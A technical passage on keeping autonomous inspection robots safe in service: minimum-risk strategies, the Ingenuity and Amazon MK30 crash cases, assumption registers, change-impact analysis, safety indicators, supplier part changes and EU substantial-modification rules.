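A robot that stops in a radiation field keeps absorbing radiation. Suppose its electronics tolerate a total dose of 50 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) and the dose rate in the room is 5 gray an hour. If the robot waits 14 hours for the morning shift, it absorbs 70 gray and will probably fail, and a person may then have to fetch it. Driving out takes six minutes and adds 0.5 gray. The robot should leave while its electronics can still tolerate the dose from the trip and from a second attempt if the first route is blocked.

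On a railway in service, a stopped robot is an obstacle. A train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 550 m to stop, and the driver may not see a small robot until the train is much closer than that. The minimum-risk state is therefore off the track, and the robot needs a way to get there even if a drive motor fails. If the operator has closed the line, stopping on the track may be safe.

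The example robot can stand still almost anywhere, but the integrator must decide when it should drive home instead. Driving home is sensible only if the parts needed for the trip are within their limits. If the computer overheats, the navigation software that would steer the robot home may be unreliable, so the safety controller should stop the robot at once. In dense fog on wet ground, the scanner can protect a walking person only if the robot travels at about 0.25 m/s or slower, so a 180 m drive home would take at least 12 minutes. Stopping with a warning light on is better, as long as no vehicles use the yard.

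The integrator then has to show that the robot carries out the strategy. Fog can't be scheduled, but a technician can feed false visibility readings to the monitor while the robot is at the far end of the yard. The trials should include a low battery, a blocked route home and a lost radio link. As with the person detector, 59 trials without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the response fails no more than 5% of the time. Trials with false readings test only the response, so the integrator also needs to compare the visibility sensor with the marker posts in real fog.

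### Ingenuity's last flight

NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity outlasted its original operating assumptions. NASA's *NEPP Investments and Their Impact on Ingenuity's Success* (2021) reports that commercial parts make up the vast majority of the helicopter. These include the Snapdragon 801 phone processor that ran the navigation software and the off-the-shelf sensor in the downward-facing camera, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *JPL*. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built Ingenuity, planned up to five flights in 30 days. The helicopter made 72 in almost three years, according to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024).

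Mars has no GPS, so the helicopter estimated its horizontal speed by tracking features such as pebbles from one camera image to the next. The software assumed that these features lay on a plane of known slope. In effect, its operational domain was flat ground with plenty of visible texture, and JPL chose the first airfield to match.

On later flights over rougher ground, hills made the software behave as if the helicopter were veering, so it steered to correct an error that did not exist. NASA's *Flight 34 Was Short But Significant* describes the software update the team flew in November 2022, which used elevation maps to deal with this problem. The update extended the domain to hillier terrain, but elevation maps cannot make up for the lack of texture in smooth sand.

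Ingenuity also had a minimum-risk action, a program called LAND_NOW that landed it as soon as possible in any of a few dozen abnormal situations. On flight 53, in July 2023, the navigation camera dropped too many images, and the helicopter landed by itself 74 seconds into a planned 136-second flight, according to JPL's *NASA's Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Flies Again After Unscheduled Landing* (2023). It flew again less than two weeks later.

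Ingenuity's Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop. According to JPL's *After Three Years on Mars, NASA’s Ingenuity Helicopter Mission Ends* (2024), the team wanted to establish where the helicopter was after the previous flight ended in an emergency landing. Ingenuity took off from among steep sand ripples with few features, climbed to 12 m, hovered and began its descent 19 seconds after take-off. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. The helicopter reached the ground within another 12 seconds, moving sideways too fast. JPL gives several possible explanations for the damage, since the investigators had no witnesses and no flight recorder. In the most likely one, the helicopter hit the slope of a ripple and tipped, and the sudden movement snapped all four blades. SpaceNews reports that Håvard Grip, the helicopter's first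 pilot, said steep local slopes may have contributed.

In this account, the camera and processor were still working until the impact, but the sand had too few visible features for them to track. A second identical camera would have had the same problem. An emergency landing would not have helped either, because Ingenuity was already landing and needed a good speed estimate to do so safely. In the last metre, where dust might obscure the camera and altimeter, the original landing procedure relied on a motion sensor instead. That sensor measures changes in speed, so it could not have corrected an existing error in the sideways speed estimate.

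A computer can count the features in view, and JPL could have set a minimum. An alarm 20 seconds into flight 72 would have left about 12 seconds to respond and probably no better option than the landing already under way. It would have been more useful to count features in images of the ground ahead while the team was still choosing routes and the helicopter could still land on pebbles.

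## Keeping the safety case true as parts and sites change

Ingenuity needed new software when it moved to rougher ground, and an inspection robot may stay in service much longer than the helicopter did. The top claim in SACE's argument is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, but Hawkins and colleagues cover only the work engineers do before deployment. They leave out operational safety management, the work of keeping the system safe in use.

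Each of the illustrative changes below could make a claim about the example robot false.

| What changes | Example | Claim that may become false |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | the scanner's maker releases a new version | the certificate covers the scanner's software |
| Substituted part | a new motor has more play in its gears | the robot stops within the tested distance |
| Wear | the brakes weaken | the scanner's protective field is long enough |
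| Season | workers put on rain hoods in November | the person detector recognises every adult at 7 m |
| Site layout | a contractor installs a second glass partition | an opaque strip covers all glass near the route |
| Task | the owner adds a heavy gas sensor | the robot carries no more than 8 kg |

The integrator can require a review before anyone installs firmware, replaces a part or adds a task. Changes such as brake wear or the onset of winter happen without a decision to review, so the integrator can find them only by measuring.

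### The MK30 crashes

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), the first drone dropped a package at a dummy house, returned to its pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 m) it cut the power to its six propellers and fell. Four minutes later, the second drone did the same at 183 feet (56 m).

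RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation record WPR25LA063, which gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" that led to a loss of power in flight. This establishes the source of the wrong altitude, but not which sensor was involved or whether the weather contributed. The NTSB classed the weather as visual meteorological conditions, which allow pilots to fly by sight but can include light rain.

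Reports differ on whether it was raining. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made their LiDAR sensors more prone to errors in rain. The software then took the faulty readings to mean that the drones had landed. But according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The rain is therefore doubtful, since a final report deserves more weight than earlier documents, but there is no such doubt about the update's role.

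Bloomberg's unnamed sources also pointed to Amazon's removal of the squat switches from the MK30. These were two metal prongs on the previous model, the MK27, that the ground pushed in when the drone landed. The MK27 registered a landing only if at least two of its three sensors (the LiDAR and the two switches) agreed, so a wrong LiDAR reading alone should not have stopped the propellers. Amazon called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that the old system would have prevented the crashes. It also said it had found ways to replicate the missing sensors. The MK27's voting rule supports the sources' account, but it doesn't show that the switches would have worked that morning.

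One of the sources suggested that Amazon removed them because the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet, whereas the MK27 was designed to be able to land in customers' gardens. But the MK30 still has to detect a landing when it returns to its base. Before removing a part, an integrator should look for every function that uses it, including functions still needed after the task changes. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the two changes were also more dangerous together than either alone, because the first removed a check on the altitude reading and the second made that reading wrong.

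Amazon paused deliveries in January 2025 but said the crashes were not the "primary reason". It explained that dust at its Phoenix site could sometimes disturb an altitude sensor, although this had never caused a safety event in service. Amazon changed the drones, tested them and resumed flights with Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approval. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reports that Amazon evaluated the changes in more than 5,000 test flights. However, Amazon gives 5,166 flights and 908 hours as its total to date, so some of those flights may have used older software and would be weaker evidence for the changes.

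A changed site may have caused a later pair of crashes. In October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, the second while the crane's operator was still investigating the first impact. Amazon plans routes using a model of known obstacles in the area, which might not include a newly arrived crane. In November, the NTSB was still reviewing the collisions. In both pairs of crashes, the second drone kept flying after the first had hit something or fallen. When robots share software or a map, operators should stop all of them after one unexplained crash, and someone on the site needs the authority to do so within minutes.

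### A register of assumptions

The integrator can record each assumption behind the safety case in a register, along with its owner, measurement, threshold and action. These entries for the example robot are illustrative.

| Assumption | Owner | Measurement | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot brakes at 0.45 m/s² or more on a wet floor | maintenance technician | monthly test stops on a wetted strip | below 0.47 m/s² | repair the robot before its next patrol |
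| The gate stays locked during patrols | site owner | switch on the gate | any opening | stop the robot and find out who opened the gate |
| The strip on the glass has no gaps | shift supervisor | weekly walk along the route | any gap | close that part of the route |
| The scanner runs the certified software | integrator | version check at every start | any other version | prevent the robot from starting |
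| Conditions leave the domain during a patrol at most once in 1,000 hours | integrator | fixed weather instruments and patrol log | five exits in 1,000 hours | reopen the claim and keep the robot indoors |

The braking threshold is slightly stricter than the assumption, so that the technician can act before the assumption becomes false. At 0.70 m/s on a wet floor, the example robot needs the scanner's full 4 m field to protect a walking person, including a 50 mm allowance for brake wear. If its deceleration falls by 2%, from 0.50 to 0.49 m/s², the robot and the person together cover another 56 mm during the stop, which uses up the whole allowance. A monthly test could easily miss such a small loss. If the integrator lowers the wet speed limit to 0.65 m/s, the field remains long enough until the deceleration reaches 0.45 m/s², a 10% loss that a technician can reasonably expect to detect.

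Each owner needs the time to take the measurement and the authority to carry out the action. A supervisor who has to call the integrator before closing the hall will probably let the robot finish its patrol. The integrator should also agree the register with the site owner before delivery, because if nobody has agreed to check an assumption, there is no evidence after the first day that it still holds.

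### Working out what a change affects

*Change-impact analysis* means finding every claim that a change affects, then deciding which need new evidence. Suppose the scanner's maker releases firmware that fixes a security fault but adds one 40 ms scan to the response time. At 0.65 m/s, the robot travels another 2.6 cm during the delay, and a walking person travels another 6.4 cm. With worn brakes, the robot then needs a field of about 4.07 m, which the scanner can't provide.

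| Claim | After the update | What the integrator does |
|---|---|---|
| The robot protects a walking person on a wet floor at 0.65 m/s | invalid | lowers the limit to 0.63 m/s and repeats the stopping tests |
| The scanner's certificate applies | uncertain | asks for a certificate or statement that covers the new version |
| The scanner detects the strip on the glass | uncertain | drives past the strip in both directions |
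| The scanner works in rain up to 10 mm/h | uncertain | compares the old and new manuals |
| The holding brakes keep the stopped robot on the ramp | valid | records why the update cannot affect them |

The domain table is a good place to start because its last column lists the part that each limit protects. But changing one part can affect another even when the two exchange no data. A faster computer may heat the sensor beside it, and a heavier battery may lengthen the stopping distance. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that changing a tool or payload can alter a robot's inertia, braking distance and sensor coverage, and treats this as a reason to update the operating limits and retest that configuration.

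An integrator can also be too cautious by repeating every test after every update, since the site may put off security fixes if it can't spare the robot for a month. Instead, the integrator can run a short set of standard tests after each change, such as stopping on the wet ramp, detecting a dark target and cutting the radio link. It then adds tests for the claims that the analysis marks as invalid or uncertain. Before a new software version controls the robot, the integrator can also run it on recorded sensor data, including data from rain and dust, and compare its output with the old version's.

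### Safety performance indicators

The last row of the register uses a *safety performance indicator*, a measurement with a threshold that tests a claim in the safety case. The term comes from UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. An ordinary performance indicator, such as the number of patrols the robot completes, can improve while safety gets worse. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) cites work that derives the monitoring requirements from the safety case. This is better than starting with the data the robot already logs, because monitoring the most important assumptions may require a new sensor.

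UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which count outcomes such as accidents and system failures, from leading indicators, which give earlier warning. For the example robot, a lagging indicator would be the number of people it touches, and a leading one would be the number of times someone comes within 4 m before the person detector recognises them. The site needs both because it might go years without an injury even if the detector were getting worse.

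Engineers still have to decide how much one bad result should reduce their confidence. *CUBICS* (2026) observes that runtime monitors typically report whether a system has violated a constraint, without giving a level of confidence in its failure probability. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, calculate such a level for a network that detects traffic cones. They divide the opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. For r successes and s failures,

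belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

In tests before deployment, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. If it then missed ten cones in a row at one construction site, adding those misses to the old counts would lower belief only to 0.952, because thousands of earlier results outweigh them. Herd and Heinemann therefore use a rule that raises confidence gradually while there are no violations but shifts belief to disbelief as soon as one occurs.

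Their rule gives a quick warning, but they acknowledge that the result is no longer an ordinary Bayesian probability. It also assumes that successive periods of observation are independent. Their demonstration ran in a simulator that records where every cone is, so the software could count its misses. A robot in a yard has no such record, so counting misses there requires fixed cameras or another independent source, as the encounter log does.

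### When a count should reopen a claim

The register assumes at most one domain exit in 1,000 hours. Suppose five occur. If exits are independent and the expected number is m, the chance of k or more is

P(k or more) = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + m^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

With m = 1 and k = 5, this is 1 − 0.3679 × 2.7083, or about 0.4%.

| Exits in 1,000 hours | Chance of at least this many if the assumption is true |
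|---|---|
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.4% |

Two exits would be unremarkable if the assumption were true, but five or more would have only a 0.4% chance of occurring, so the integrator should reopen the claim. The 0.4% is not the probability that the assumption is true, which also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 1.6 to 11.7 exits per 1,000 hours.

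The increase affects other claims too. If the monitor misses 5% of exits and there is one exit per 1,000 hours, a PL d target allows at most one missed exit in 50 to leave somebody unprotected. At five exits per 1,000 hours, the limit becomes one in 250, which the old evidence may not support.

The integrator should act at the fifth exit rather than wait for the 1,000 hours to end. The chance of five exits in the first 300 hours would be less than 1 in 60,000. The integrator should also check the dates of the exits. If all five occurred in one foggy week, they are not independent, so the 0.4% is too low. The safety case may still have underestimated how long fog lasts at the site.

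A large fleet will produce some false alarms. If thirty robots each have a true rate of one exit per 1,000 hours, there is a 10% chance that at least one will record five or more exits in 1,000 hours by luck. Pooling the fleet's results reduces this problem but can hide one bad site, so the integrator needs both the total and the separate counts. By the 3/t rule, even a robot with no exits in 1,000 hours could have a true rate as high as three per 1,000 hours.

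Event counts are an unsuitable trigger for reviewing claims when the events are severe. The integrator should reopen the relevant claims the first time the robot hits a person, however many hours it has operated before then.

### Continuous assurance and the nuclear robot

Keeping the register and the safety case consistent by hand is slow and error-prone when there are hundreds of claims. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes software that links each claim to its evidence, its monitors and the estimated cost of replacing the evidence. If a monitor detects a false assumption, or confidence in a claim falls below a set level such as 0.95, the software would reopen the claim. After an update, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then plan a new proof, simulation or manual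 review for the invalid and uncertain ones.

One example is a robot such as the Scout Mini, which visits four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. Its safety controller has three modes. The robot patrols at full speed until the dose rate passes a first threshold, then slows down. Above a second threshold, it enters Emergency Retrieval, where it stops and waits for someone to recover it. In the slower mode and Emergency Retrieval, the controller ignores commands from the operator and the navigation software.

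Abeywickrama and colleagues checked this design with two kinds of model checker. One explored all 209 states in the model of the safety controller and showed that the controller cannot get stuck. The other calculated probabilities, such as the chance that the robot completes its route or enters a forbidden zone. They also wrote a plugin that repeats the probability calculations whenever an engineer saves changes to the list of required properties, then rebuilds that part of the safety argument.

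The plugin belongs to the design phase, the only phase built so far. The monitors that would reopen claims during operation and the tools for analysing later changes are future work. Engineers still have to link the first model checker's results to the argument and add the labels for monitors and costs by hand.

Automatic updates keep the argument consistent with the model, but the model may not match what the robot should do. For example, Abeywickrama and colleagues model Emergency Retrieval as the robot stopping where it is, but call it "immediate withdrawal" when discussing regulators' principles. The difference matters in strong radiation, and repeating the proofs would not reveal it. An integrator can still adopt the method on a small scale now, with a spreadsheet that links each claim to its tests, software versions and row in the register.

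### Withdrawing the robot and bringing it back

While a claim is open, the robot must not rely on it. Sometimes that means stopping the robot, but the integrator can often narrow the domain instead. After the five exits, the example robot can patrol the hall while the integrator investigates the fog in the yard. But if the technician finds that the brakes are weak, the robot has to stop, because every patrol relies on them.

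Restoring the previous software can be unsafe. If the integrator has replaced the motor drives since that version was last in use, the old software may never have been tested with the new drives. The integrator should therefore save each complete configuration that passes its tests, including the settings and the map, and restore it as a whole, only if the hardware still matches.

Someone other than the engineer who made the correction should check the new evidence before the robot returns to service. The integrator should retire the robot if that evidence is no longer available, for instance because a part has passed its certified lifetime and has no acceptable replacement.

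### When the supplier changes the part

A supplier may change a part's internals without changing its name. Bethel and colleagues expect American robots to contain components of unverifiable origin for the foreseeable future, and suppliers and specifications to keep changing for years as domestic production grows. The FCC's restrictions do not affect models that are already authorised, but they may prevent an American integrator from buying a foreign chassis's successor when the old model goes out of production.

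Bethel and colleagues call for formal interfaces that specify what a robot's control software needs from each component. An integrator can write a simple version before ordering a replacement. For the example robot's motors, it might list torque at low battery voltage, gear play, response time and heat output, with limits from the robot's own tests. The old motor's data sheet is a poor substitute because it mixes what the robot needs with the supplier's design choices. Finding the limits may take some work, because Bethel and colleagues report that little research has measured how much gear play, uneven torque or sensor degradation a robot's control software can tolerate.

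They also want machine-readable bills of materials that list every subcomponent containing logic, signed software updates, and hardware attestation, which verifies a device's identity electronically. These measures would reveal many substitutions, but a correctly identified chip can still perform badly in the cold. Switching suppliers may not help either if both suppliers buy the same chip from a third company.

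Until suppliers provide such records, the integrator can require notice of changes in the purchase contract and test the parts on arrival. Testing only a few samples can easily miss a changed part. If three sensors in a delivery of thirty contain a different detector chip, testing three at random has only a 28% chance of including at least one of them, and testing ten still has only a 72% chance. A quick test on every unit, such as measuring a dark target at a fixed distance, is more useful than a thorough test on a few.

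Bethel and colleagues propose testing components as potentially adversarial until proven otherwise. No practical test can exclude hidden functions in a complex chassis computer, and the tools the group wants for finding such functions are still a subject for research. The integrator can limit the damage by making sure that the computer cannot override the certified stop or install its own updates. The computer must also be able to work without a connection to the supplier.

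### When a modified robot needs a new manufacturer

Under the EU's new Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change to a machine that has already reached the market or entered service is a *substantial modification* if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk in a way that requires further protection. This protection must either involve guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or be needed for the machine's stability or mechanical strength.

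Whoever makes a substantial modification legally becomes the manufacturer. Their duties cover the part of the machine that the change affects, or the whole machine if the change affects its overall safety. Suppose the owner of the example site fits a valve-opening arm that could crush someone's hand, and has to connect a new protective device to the safety controller. This would probably be a substantial modification, and the owner would need a new conformity assessment. A taller camera mast could also be a substantial modification if the robot needs more ballast to avoid tipping on the ramp.

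A firmware update that the integrator planned and included in its risk assessment is not a substantial modification. The integrator should describe such updates specifically, because a general reference to "future software" is unlikely to show that the integrator foresaw a particular risk. A planned update still needs a change-impact analysis, since a change can invalidate a safety claim without meeting the legal definition of a substantial modification.

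The legal test also applies only to changes in the machine. If the owner starts leaving the yard gate open, nobody has modified the robot, but children can now enter an area where the safety case assumes there are only adults. The owner has no duty under this rule to tell the integrator, so the integrator should require it in the contract.
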